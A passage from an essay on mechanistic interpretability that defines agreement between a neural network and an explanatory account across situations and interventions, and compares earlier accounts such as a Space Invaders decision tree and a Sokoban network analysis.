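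The choice between understanding an agent and approximating it is partly a false one, because every explanation leaves something out. It is more useful to ask what an account preserves and over what range. Let N be the network and E the account. For a set of situations X and a set of interventions I, their agreement is

$A(X, I) = \Pr[E_i(x) = N_i(x)]$

Here $x$ is a situation drawn from $X$, and $i$ is an intervention drawn from $I$. $N_i(x)$ is what the network does in $x$ after $i$, and $E_i(x)$ is what the account predicts. If $I$ contains only "change nothing", $A$ is the fidelity of a surrogate. If $I$ contains swaps between the parts that the account names, $A$ is its interchange intervention accuracy.

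A surrogate can therefore score 100% on the first and do badly on the second, like the one that computed y = 6x directly. The table describes some earlier accounts in these terms.

| Account | What it preserves | Over what range |
|---|---|---|
| Tree copied from a Space Invaders agent | 99.5% of the agent's actions | New runs of the game, but only 65.3% with added randomness |
| Bracket model cut to four dimensions | Nearly all outputs | Familiar structures, but not new ones |
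| Graph of the Dallas prompt | The output, and the effect of replacing Texas with California | One prompt, with attention taken as given |
| Two heads that recall capitals | The effect of swapping those heads, over 90% of the time | Prompts from one generator |
| Account of the Sokoban network | Most steps from board to move, and the effect of editing planned pushes 86.3% of the time | Mainly 10 by 10 boards, with 21 of 96 channels unexplained |

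All of these are approximations. The Sokoban account has the best claim to count as understanding because it covers several kinds of intervention and traces the internal causes between them, while the Space Invaders tree covers only actions. Someone who can steer an agent in one direction knows the effect of one intervention but may be unable to predict the effect of any other.

High agreement isn't enough, because an account also has to be simple enough for somebody to use. The network itself, used as its own account, would score 100% for every X and I, but nobody would learn anything from it. The pragmatists are right that how much detail an account can leave out depends on what its user wants to do. But once the user has chosen the situations and interventions that matter, how well the account agrees with the network is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

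A simple account that agrees closely with a network across a wide range of situations and interventions might still fall short of understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, which suggests that an account could predict well and still miss the network's explanation. But the hand-built XOR network seems to contain two explanations, and both passed the same interchange test. The field has no agreed standard for settling such cases. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.
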